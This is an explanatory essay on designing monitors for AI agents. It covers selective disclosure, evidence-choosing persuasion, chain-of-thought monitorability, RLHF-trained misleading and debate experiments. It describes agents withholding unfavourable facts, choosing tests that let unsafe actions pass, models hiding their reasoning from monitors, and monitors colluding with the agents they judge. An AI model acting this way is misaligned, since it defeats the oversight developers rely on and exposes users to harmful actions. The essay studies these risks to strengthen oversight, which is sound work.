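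If agents never showed their records, the monitor would put the chance of safety at 50%. Agents with a 70% or 90% record would then do better to show it. Once they do, a silent agent must have a record of 10%, 30% or 50%, which average 30%. An agent with a 50% record then gains by showing it. That lowers the average for silent agents to 20%, so an agent with a 30% record shows it too. Only the worst record stays hidden, and the monitor correctly reads silence as a 10% chance of safety. Milgrom (1981) derived this result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman whose buyers assume that anything left unsaid about a product is unfavourable.

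The argument breaks down if the agent may have no record to show. Suppose half of all agents never looked, and the monitor can't tell which. Silence might now be innocent, so agents with a 10% or 30% record can hide among those that never looked. The monitor's best estimate after silence is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 30\%}{0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 41\%.$$

An agent with a 50% record still gains by showing that record, so the process stops there. A deletion with a 10% chance of being safe now appears to have a 40% chance.

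A developer can close this gap by giving monitors a log of what the agent looked up, so they know when it is withholding something. The monitoring system can also fetch important facts itself. For example, Anthropic now shows the monitor a project's current state before Claude Code runs a command that could discard unsaved changes to it, so the monitor doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

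### Claims the monitor cannot check

Some of what an agent knows is hard to verify in time, such as its impression of how much risk the developer would accept. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that an adviser can communicate only broad categories when the listener can't check anything and the two want somewhat different things.

Suppose the agent knows what share of some old files can safely be deleted, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The monitor wants to allow exactly that share to be deleted. The agent always wants to delete 10 percentage points more. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the share it wants and the share allowed.

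Precise reports can't work here. If the monitor believed them, the agent would add 10 points to each one. If the monitor subtracted 10 points to compensate, the agent would add 20. But the agent can honestly report whether the safe share is above or below some boundary, $a$. The monitor then permits the middle of the reported range, which is $a/2$ for "below" and $(1+a)/2$ for "above". With a bias of $b$, an agent exactly at the boundary wants $a+b$, and it must be indifferent between the two permissions, so

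$$a + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a}{2} + \frac{1+a}{2}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad a = \frac{1}{2} - 2b.$$

With a bias of 10 points, the boundary is 30%. The monitor permits the agent to delete 15% after a report of "below" and 65% after a report of "above". If the agent observes that the safe share is 20%, its preferred amount to delete is 30%. That is closer to 15% than to 65%, so the agent has no incentive to lie.

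This crude report removes about 63% of the monitor's expected squared error, so even a biased agent's unverified claims can be useful. The agent could use up to seven categories if its bias were only 1 point, but it could convey no information if the bias were 25 points or more.

The value of an agent's word therefore depends on how far its aims differ from the monitor's. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the two sides want the same thing, and talk is useless when their interests are exactly opposed. Real agents may fall anywhere in this range. Anthropic distinguishes between overeager agents, agents that make honest mistakes, agents that follow instructions planted by an outsider, and agents with goals of their own. An overeager agent resembles the one in the example. An honestly mistaken agent has no bias, but it will sincerely repeat its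 mistake to the monitor. A monitor should give almost no weight to unchecked claims from the last two kinds, but it usually doesn't know which kind of agent it is reading.

### Persuasion by choosing what to investigate

Even if the monitor can check everything, the agent may influence the verdict by choosing which evidence to gather. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analyse a prosecutor who decides what to investigate but must report the full results honestly. The judge reasons perfectly and knows the prosecutor wants a conviction, yet the prosecutor can win more convictions than a complete investigation would produce.

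Suppose 30 of every 100 proposed actions are safe, and the monitor approves any action that is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no further evidence, each action is only 30% likely to be safe, so the monitor blocks them all. If it had a test that perfectly separated safe from unsafe actions, it would approve the 30 safe ones.

An agent that wants as many approvals as possible would choose a different test, one that passes all 30 safe actions and exactly 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. An action that passes then has a 50% chance of being safe, which is just enough for approval, so the monitor approves all 60, including the 30 unsafe ones.

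| Evidence | Safe actions blocked (false alarms) | Unsafe actions approved (misses) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Perfect test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test that suits the agent | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The total number of errors is the same as with no evidence, so this ideal monitor is no worse off by its own standard, as Good's theorem implies. But 30 false alarms have become 30 misses. If the developer thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor's errors are now nine times as bad for the developer.

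That harm comes from a monitor whose standard for approval doesn't match the developer's priorities. If the share of safe actions is $p$ and the monitor requires a probability $\tau$ greater than $p$, the most persuasive test wins approval for a share

$$\frac{p}{\tau}$$

of all actions. An agent facing a monitor that requires 90% certainty could win approval for at most 33 actions in 100, about three of them unsafe. Those three misses, at nine times the cost, are exactly as bad as the 30 false alarms they replace. A stricter standard thus limits the damage an agent can do by choosing the evidence, provided that the monitor understands how weak the evidence is.

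In the database case, such a test could be an ordinary search of the project's own code for references to the database. The search would find nothing if the database were unused, or if its only user were a billing system kept elsewhere. The agent's report could be entirely true in either case. The agent needn't have planned this, since training that rewards approvals could teach it to favour searches that tend to find no problems.

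A monitor that treated a clean search as proof of safety would do much worse than the ideal one, because the agent could use a test that every action passes and the monitor would approve all 70 unsafe actions. To guard against this, the monitor could choose the tests itself, for instance by asking for the database's recent connections. An opposing advocate could also point out which tests the agent left out, which is part of the case for debate.

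### What monitors gain from reading the reasoning

OpenAI's 2025 study tested whether monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning. It used 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In some evaluations, the researchers changed something in the model's surroundings, such as adding a hint, and the monitor had to detect whether the change had influenced the model. In others, the model solved problems with only a few possible solutions, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model had used. In the rest, the monitor had to predict whether the model had done something the researchers could measure separately, such as cheating on a programming task.

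The scores are g-mean², the share of positive cases a monitor detects multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that detects 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, so a monitor can't score well just by flagging most cases.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The longer the models reasoned, the easier they were to monitor. When monitors checked OpenAI's o4-mini, reasoning for longer helped them more if they could read its chain of thought. But in a test of whether models tailor their moral judgments to please the user, the chain of thought gave monitors very little information.

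This advantage may be smaller when the monitor's job is to block dangerous commands. In several of the evaluations, the monitor has to judge why a model did something, and the model's reasoning reveals more about that than its actions do. To recognise that a command would delete a production database, a monitor may need only the command itself.

The advantage also depends on the model using its reasoning to do its task. *Persuasion Attacks Can Decrease Effectiveness of CoT Monitoring* reports that when models were instructed to argue for forbidden actions, monitors that could read their reasoning approved more of those actions on average than monitors that could not.

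Newer models have become harder to monitor through their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what they wrote in their chains of thought, and considered this good for monitoring. In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that September, OpenAI said the model was better at controlling its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to monitor.

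OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons to expect this to continue. Models that predict text better after their initial training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Later reinforcement learning, or training on text written by other models, can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but still concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that when the UK AI Security Institute tested models without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong mathematics competitor about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models.

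The permission monitor for Claude Code doesn't read the agent's prose, partly because it did worse on overeager actions when it saw that prose and tool outputs. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. The test added both kinds of text at once, so it doesn't show how much harm the prose did by itself.

People may respond differently to explanations. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of its requests to run a particular command. This suggests that people think harder about a proposal in plain language than about yet another command. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference doesn't show that explanations help them catch dangerous actions.

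### Training on people's approval

A model can learn to write convincing justifications without anyone asking it to. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people are likely to rate highly. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct program.

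After the training, the models' answers convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted, which corresponds to a monitor's miss rate, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programs.

Simple selection could produce this effect. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are obviously wrong and people accept 20% of them, while the other half are plausible and people accept 70%. People accept 45% overall. If training on approval makes 90% of the wrong answers plausible, people will accept 65% of them, even if the model is wrong as often as before.

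In 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original study's code and reported serious bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for the models to game. After correcting these bugs in one of the experiments, they found no evidence of the effect. The original study also used small models and hurried judges, so it is weak evidence of how much today's training methods mislead careful monitors.

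The same selection could still affect chains of thought if developers train models on monitors' verdicts. If a monitor reads an agent's reasoning and the developer rewards the agent for each approval, training would favour reasoning that the monitor approves, whether or not it reflects how the agent reached its decision. Developers who want chains of thought to stay informative should therefore be careful about training on the verdicts of monitors that read them.

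### Hearing the model after a first verdict

A monitor could also judge an action without the agent's explanation, and then let the agent respond. Claude Code doesn't allow this kind of appeal. When its monitor blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes to the user.

A reply may come too late, after the judge has already settled on a verdict. Academics often make this complaint about peer review, where authors can answer reviewers' criticisms but scores rarely change much. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, ran a randomised experiment with 108 researchers to test whether reviewers anchor on their own first scores.

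One group of reviewers scored a deliberately flawed version of a paper, then saw a corrected version and could revise their scores. A second group saw only the corrected version. If the first group's original scores influenced their revisions, their revised scores should have been lower than the second group's.

The flaw lowered the first scores. If one reviewer is picked at random from each group, there was a 64% chance that the one who saw only the corrected paper rated the quality of the paper's evaluation higher, counting ties as half. After the revisions, the chance was about 50% for both that rating and the overall score. The experiment therefore found no significant evidence of anchoring, although 108 participants may have been too few to detect a small effect.

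This gives some support to having the monitor judge first and read the reply afterwards, at least when the reply fixes a real problem. The experiment didn't include replies that only seemed to fix a problem, and a monitor that readily revises its judgment may do so for bad arguments as well as good ones. To test this, a developer could give monitors a mixture of sound and unsound replies and measure the correction and corruption rates.

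## Letting judges hear opposing arguments

An agent defending its own action can leave out facts that count against it, such as checks it skipped. A second model with access to the same systems could point out these omissions. In debate, models may challenge each other this way before a judge, who decides between them.

### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person decides which copy said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. Both copies may choose the same answer, so neither has to lie.

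The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose two models debate where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to think of passports, because each side has a reason to raise what the other leaves out. The debate can also stay short, because the steps that nobody attacks are probably sound if an opponent would have attacked any false one.

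Irving and colleagues use the counting of prime numbers to show how a judge could settle a question too large to check directly. The same method works for a database. Suppose an agent claims that exactly 700 of 1,024 records are duplicates, and its opponent says the count is wrong. The agent must then give a count for each half of the records, and the two counts must add up to 700. If 700 is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. Each round halves the records in dispute, so after ten rounds only one is left, which the judge can look up. A million records would take 20 rounds.

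Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could change its answer. This is a reason to make both sides state their positions before they argue.

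### Arguments too tangled to refute

An opponent may know that an argument is wrong and still be unable to find the mistake. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. In its simplest example, a dishonest debater claims that a very large number has no prime factors, because it has none below some value and none above it. One of those two claims must be false. The honest debater would have to find the factors to say which, and may not have enough computation to do so.

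Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and there is time to check 20. An honest debater who can't tell where the mistake is has a 2% chance of finding it. If the debater misses it, the judge sees a long argument that has passed every check, one debater who vouches for it, and another who insists it must be wrong somewhere. A sound argument under a dishonest attack would look almost the same. Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and concluded that a dishonest debater could build a flawed argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying.

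The original theory put no limit on the debaters' computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only modest computing power, even against an opponent with far more. In 2025 they published a protocol aimed specifically at obfuscated arguments.

How much this matters for monitoring depends on the action. Someone can probably settle a dispute about deleting a database by looking up a few facts, but a dispute about whether 10,000 lines of new code contain a subtle flaw is much more like the 1,000-step argument.

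### Why a forced adviser is a weak comparison

To find out whether an opponent helps, researchers need to know how well the judge does without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual comparison, called consultancy. A single expert argues for one answer, and the judge can ask the expert questions. The researchers choose the answer at random, so the expert argues for the wrong one half the time. They describe this as a worst case of training on human approval, in which a model has learned to defend falsehoods.

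Forcing the consultant to be wrong so often makes debate look better than it would if compared with a real adviser. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a consultant's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the consultant is right half of the time, the judge is right in 65% of cases. If the consultant picks its own answers and is right 85% of the time, the same judge is right in 82.5% of cases, only because it sees fewer wrong answers.

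In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger proposed in 2024, the consultant argues for the answer it prefers rather than an assigned one. This makes it a fairer baseline than forced consultancy for testing whether adding an opponent helps a judge more than ordinary advice does. Developers can still use forced consultancy to learn about an agent that has decided to deceive.

### The first experiments

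In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested short debates between people and found no benefit. Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates, recruiting members of New York University's debate team to argue about science fiction stories. The judge could read only the short quotations from the stories that the debaters chose. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories with AI debaters and questions that had two possible answers.

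| Study | Debaters | Judges | No help | One forced adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The results of Michael and colleagues fit this pattern. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. In about half of the judges' mistakes with human consultants, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from a dishonest consultant.

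*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate beat forced consultancy on all of them. When the model could choose which answer to argue for, it chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges who heard only this model believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When a second model argued the other side, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. For a safety monitor, that would mean fewer misses and more false alarms.

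### Splitting the benefit into parts

Unlike a judge with one consultant, a judge in a debate hears a case for each answer, can compare the two cases side by side, and sees each debater respond to the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) added these features one at a time in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained a small Llama model to argue about the same kind of stories and trained a version of GPT-4 Turbo to judge.

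| What the judge reads | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant, for a randomly chosen answer | 68% | – |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% | 4 points |
| Both consultants' arguments together | 75% | 3 points |
| A debate in which each side sees and answers the other | 77% | 2 points |

About seven of the nine points came from showing the judge arguments for both sides, written independently. The other two may not come from rebuttal, because the debaters in the last row had trained against opponents while the consultants had trained alone. Debates with a single round and no chance to reply also produced equally accurate verdicts. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by asking one model for the best case for deleting the database and another for the best case against, then showing the monitor both.

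The debaters may have been bad at rebuttal. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges scored how well debaters engaged with each other's arguments, giving 1.6 out of 5 to GPT-4 and 2.5 to people. A quarter of the judges' mistakes in debates between people came when the judge ended the debate after the first round, before either side could reply. More skilled AI debaters might make better use of the later rounds.

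Having an opponent also changed what the models learned in training. As Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win, the debaters came to quote nearly twice as much from the story, and judges became 4 points more accurate. As the consultants trained, they seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more, and judges became no more accurate. The debaters' gains in persuasiveness carried over almost fully to a judge they had not trained against, but the consultants' gains carried over much less. The consultants seem to have partly learned the quirks of the judge they trained against.

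### People judging contested claims

Judges in the story experiments had no prior opinions on the questions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who did. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them whether particular claims were true, such as one about how well homemade cloth masks block the virus compared with surgical masks. The correct answers came from a collection of 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles.

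Each participant first gave a verdict and a confidence rating alone. Over the next three rounds, either two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides or one copy argued for a randomly chosen side. Participants could question the models, which had relevant sources to cite. After the last round, participants gave a final verdict. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Participants | Debate, before and after | One adviser, before and after |
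|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both the mainstream group and the sceptics by about 7 points. A single adviser made the mainstream group worse and the sceptics better. Among the sceptics, the difference between debate and a single adviser could easily be chance. The study also covered climate claims, but only with AI judges. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges given human-like profiles were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without profiles.

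Correction and corruption rates can be calculated from the published figures. Debate corrected 74 of 165 wrong verdicts (45%), and the single adviser corrected 79 of 173 (46%). But debate corrupted only 43 of 283 right verdicts (15%), while the adviser corrupted 85 of 275 (31%). So the opponent protected verdicts that were already right, but didn't help people find their mistakes. At these rates, debate would help anyone whose accuracy beforehand was below about 75%, while the single adviser would help only those below about 60%.

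People's confidence was also more realistic with debate than with a single adviser. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 with debate and 0.335 with a single adviser (lower is better). Someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25, which is better than people did after hearing one adviser.

The comparison has the usual weakness that the adviser was wrong half of the time. People ended up right in 84% of the sessions where the adviser argued for the truth, and in 37% of those where it argued for a falsehood. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser that was right about 70% of the time would have matched debate's 70.1%, and one that was right 85% of the time would have brought people to 77%. This estimate is rough, because a real adviser's mistakes would fall mostly on the harder claims. But it suggests that an opponent helps most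 when the adviser may be trying to mislead, and could reduce accuracy when the adviser is usually right.

In a preliminary experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people answered hard questions about law, surgery and an invented language with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who talked to it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read a one-round debate were right 73% of the time. The debate may have helped them a little, but they would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answers. In the main experiment, which didn't use debate, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

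### A critic that is free to agree

Most of these experiments made someone defend an answer that the researchers knew to be false. A developer who adds a second model to a review would more likely ask it for its honest opinion. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this arrangement. A strong model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange further arguments, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

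The problems were programming tasks, which tests can check, and visual logic puzzles with one right answer. Unlike the judges in the story experiments, these judges could see the whole problem and solution. The May version of the study had five debater-judge pairings. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added three pairings on mathematics.

The study scores judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. The F1 score for correct solutions combines the share of a judge's "correct" labels that are right with the share of correct solutions it labels "correct". If 60.8% of the solutions were correct, a judge that approved every solution would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 37.8.

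| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
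| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the first three rows, full debate beat the proposer's unopposed defence by 14 to 16 points. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain on code fell to 7 points, still clearly more than chance would produce. The other two pairings from May showed no effect.

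Almost all of the improvement came from rejecting more wrong solutions. The share of verdicts that endorsed a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points in those three pairings, while wrongful rejections hardly changed. The accuracy figures in the June update imply that this share is out of all verdicts. About a quarter of the programs were wrong, so on code the judge caught roughly 28 more of every 100 wrong programs. A safety monitor with a similar improvement would miss far fewer dangers without raising more false alarms.

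Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these three pairings. Judges who saw one critique and judges who saw the full exchange gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. This agrees with the result for one-round debates in Arnesen and colleagues' study. It also means a developer needs only one critique per action, which takes much less computation. Elasky and colleagues note that rebuttals might still be useful in training, which they didn't test.

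On mathematics, the update reports gains in two of the three pairings, bringing the total to five of eight. That count depends heavily on the comparison used, because all three judges did 7 to 11 points worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the solution alone. For gpt-oss, full debate only brought the judge back to its solution-alone score, and for the smaller Qwen pairing it left the judge 5 points below that score. Compared with reading the solution alone, debate clearly helped in three of the eight pairings and gave a smaller gain of 5 points in a fourth. This is the relevant comparison for a developer whose monitor currently reads no arguments.

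One reader of the update objected that macro-F1 favours judges who give balanced verdicts, and that consultancy discourages such verdicts. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy rose by 8 to 11 points in the three successful pairings from May. The same reader argued that a critic who can agree isn't really an opponent, so the study tests a grading aid and doesn't show whether debate works between models that are trying to win. That seems right, and it makes the study more relevant to a developer deciding whether to give a monitor a second opinion.

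### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a gain. First, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge that sees only the solution. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them is not enough, because that was true of every pairing. On code, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the smaller Qwen critic was better by only 0.7 points, so neither could help its judge much.

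The second condition is that the judge must check the criticism rather than just repeat it. The researchers read samples of the judges' reasoning and counted how often a judge that reached the right verdict had worked through the problem itself. The three judges that gained had worked through the problem in at least 88% of cases when they heard only the proposer's defence, and in at least 91% when they also heard a critic. With the critic added, the rate fell from 82% to 31% for the gpt-oss judge and from 67% to 53% for the small Qwen judge.

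The evidence for the second condition is weaker. In the three successful pairings, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own, which would also happen if the judge just copied the critic. According to the June update, much of the judges' behaviour is probably rubber-stamping. The judge paired with the larger Qwen critic had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it identified correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right about a program and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong about harder problems, so some of that drop would have happened even without copying.

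A judge that copies a better critic becomes more accurate without checking anything, while copying an equally good critic changes its accuracy little. The first condition alone could therefore explain all five results from May. Checking still matters because a judge that only repeats the critic is only as trustworthy as the critic, and the developer might as well use the critic as the monitor. In the database case, if the critic wrongly approved the deletion, a monitor that copied it would approve the deletion too.

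Five pairings are also so few that an irrelevant property of the models would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two purely by chance. The two unsuccessful pairings met neither condition, so they can't show whether meeting just one would be enough. The critic and the judge in every pairing also came from the same model family, and probably shared some blind spots. A critic from another family might raise objections that the judge would miss on its own.

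A developer can test both conditions before relying on a critic. To test the first, the developer needs to run the critic and the monitor separately on cases with known answers. To test the second, the developer could give the monitor a mix of sound and false criticisms and count how often it accepts the false ones.

### Who speaks last

The order of arguments can influence the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 moral and opinion questions with a weaker model as judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker spoke last and could answer everything the first had said. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six model pairings.

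Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between debates where the two sides took turns and debates where they wrote at the same time. This is compatible with the evidence of an order effect, because an average can hide one. If the honest side speaks last in half the debates, a judge that is right in 90% of those and 70% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 80%, the same as a judge that is right 80% of the time in either order.

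In a monitoring system, however, the agent's justification would probably always come first and the critic's response second, so any bias towards the last speaker would favour the critic. Elasky and colleagues also put the critic's text last, which may explain some of its influence. A developer can have both sides write without seeing each other's text and then run the judge twice with the order swapped, as Khan and colleagues did. If the verdict changes with the order, the case probably needs further review.

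### When the judge can already see everything

Debate can't be expected to beat direct access to the evidence. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 92.5% when they read the story themselves. In all three of Kenton and colleagues' tasks with a hidden text, even the weakest judge did better when shown the text than after a debate. Much of debate's success in these experiments came from giving judges evidence they would not otherwise have seen.

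When nothing was hidden, Kenton and colleagues' results depended on the judge. Compared with answering alone, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. It made Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, less accurate, and did the same to Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself. This fits Elasky and colleagues' first condition, since a judge has little to learn from debaters who know no more than it does. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also describes a study by Rein in which people with no coding experience judged debates about code, with mostly negative findings. Those judges had plenty to learn, but perhaps couldn't follow the arguments well enough.

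If the relevant part of an agent's log is short, a developer should therefore show it to the monitor rather than add an opposing argument. An opposing argument is more likely to help if the log is too long for the monitor to read closely, or if the critic can look at systems that the monitor can't.

### Questions without a checkable answer

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with a known right answer. The experiments with the largest gains used tasks where a critic can point to something definite, such as a quotation or an input that makes a program fail. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their results extend to less clear-cut work, such as judging the design of an experiment.

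Carro and colleagues ran a rare test of debate on questions of opinion. Nobody can say whether the judge's verdicts were correct, but their consistency suggests how much the arguments mattered. The judge heard each question debated many times by different models, which took different sides, and it reached the same conclusion about 85% of the time, so it seems to have relied mostly on its own opinion. With a single adviser instead of a debate, it was slightly less consistent, at 78%.

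In the database case, a critic could settle the factual question of whether anything still uses the database by finding a recent connection. But whether "tidy up the project" gave the agent permission to delete anything is a matter of interpretation. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its own monitor were mistakes about consent, so opposing arguments may help least with the questions this monitor most often gets wrong.

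## Collusion between monitors and the monitored model

An opposing critic protects a developer only if it reports the problems it finds. Suppose the critic in the database case finds that a billing system still uses the database, but doesn't say so because it wants the deletion to go through. This is *collusion*, which means cooperation between a monitor and the monitored model, or among monitors, against the overseer's interest.

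Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate to arrange it, and tacit if they coordinate without communicating. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) takes this distinction from the study of price-fixing. Firms collude explicitly when they agree on prices at a secret meeting, and tacitly when each watches the others' prices and matches them. Software can collude tacitly without anyone intending it. The paper describes a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs that learned by trial and error came to charge more than competitive prices, although they could not communicate.

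### Telling collusion from shared error

If monitors A and B both allow a harmful deletion, the log records only two approvals. Both may have overlooked the risk to the billing system, believed a misleading explanation from the agent, or seen the risk and covered it up. Measuring the correlation between their errors doesn't distinguish these cases. The difference matters because more evidence can help a monitor that overlooked the risk, but it won't stop a monitor from hiding what it finds.

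Idowu and colleagues think the fundamental difficulty in monitoring for collusion is that systems with similar training will behave similarly even if they aren't coordinating.

A developer could test whether a monitor's misses depend on whose action it is judging by showing it the same harmful commands twice, labelled once as the work of a copy of itself and once as the work of an unrelated model. If the monitor missed 40% of 60 commands under the first label and 17% under the second, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. The gap would show favouritism but not necessarily a cover-up, because the extra misses could be honest errors by a monitor that rates copies of itself as more reliable. The test would also fail to detect a monitor that covered for every agent equally, since it would show no gap.

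### A supervisor the worker can pay

Economists have a standard model of a supervisor who might side with the person being supervised. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) studied an organisation with an owner, a supervisor and a worker. He argued that coalitions inside an organisation can greatly reduce both the effort put into supervision and the information that reaches the top.

In a simplified version, a worker needs at least £100 to make a hard job worth the effort and £60 for an easy one, but the owner can't tell which jobs are which. To get the hard jobs done, the owner pays £100 for every job, so the worker gains £40 on each easy one. The owner then hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof that a job is easy. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it. If the supervisor shows it, the owner pays only £60.

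The worker would give up to £40 to keep the supervisor quiet. Secret payments tend to lose value on the way, so let $k$ be the share that reaches the supervisor and $S$ the worker's stake. The supervisor reports honestly only if the owner's bonus for reporting, $b$, is at least as large as the best bribe:

$$b \ge kS.$$

If the supervisor receives the full value of a bribe, the bonus must be £40, which is everything the owner saves by knowing the truth. If half of each bribe is lost, a £20 bonus is enough and the owner keeps the other £20. The owner may be able to recover some of the bonus by lowering the supervisor's ordinary pay. The owner can therefore lower the required bonus by making side payments harder or by reducing what the worker gains from the supervisor's silence.

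A worker can also pay a supervisor not to look for evidence. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model. A monitor that never opens the database's connection records has no evidence from them to conceal, so a developer should log which evidence each monitor examined as well as its verdict.

Some of this applies to AI systems. A monitor can withhold a fact it has found, and it has more reason to do so the more it gains from the agent's success. Reducing that gain, whatever form it takes, should make withholding less likely.

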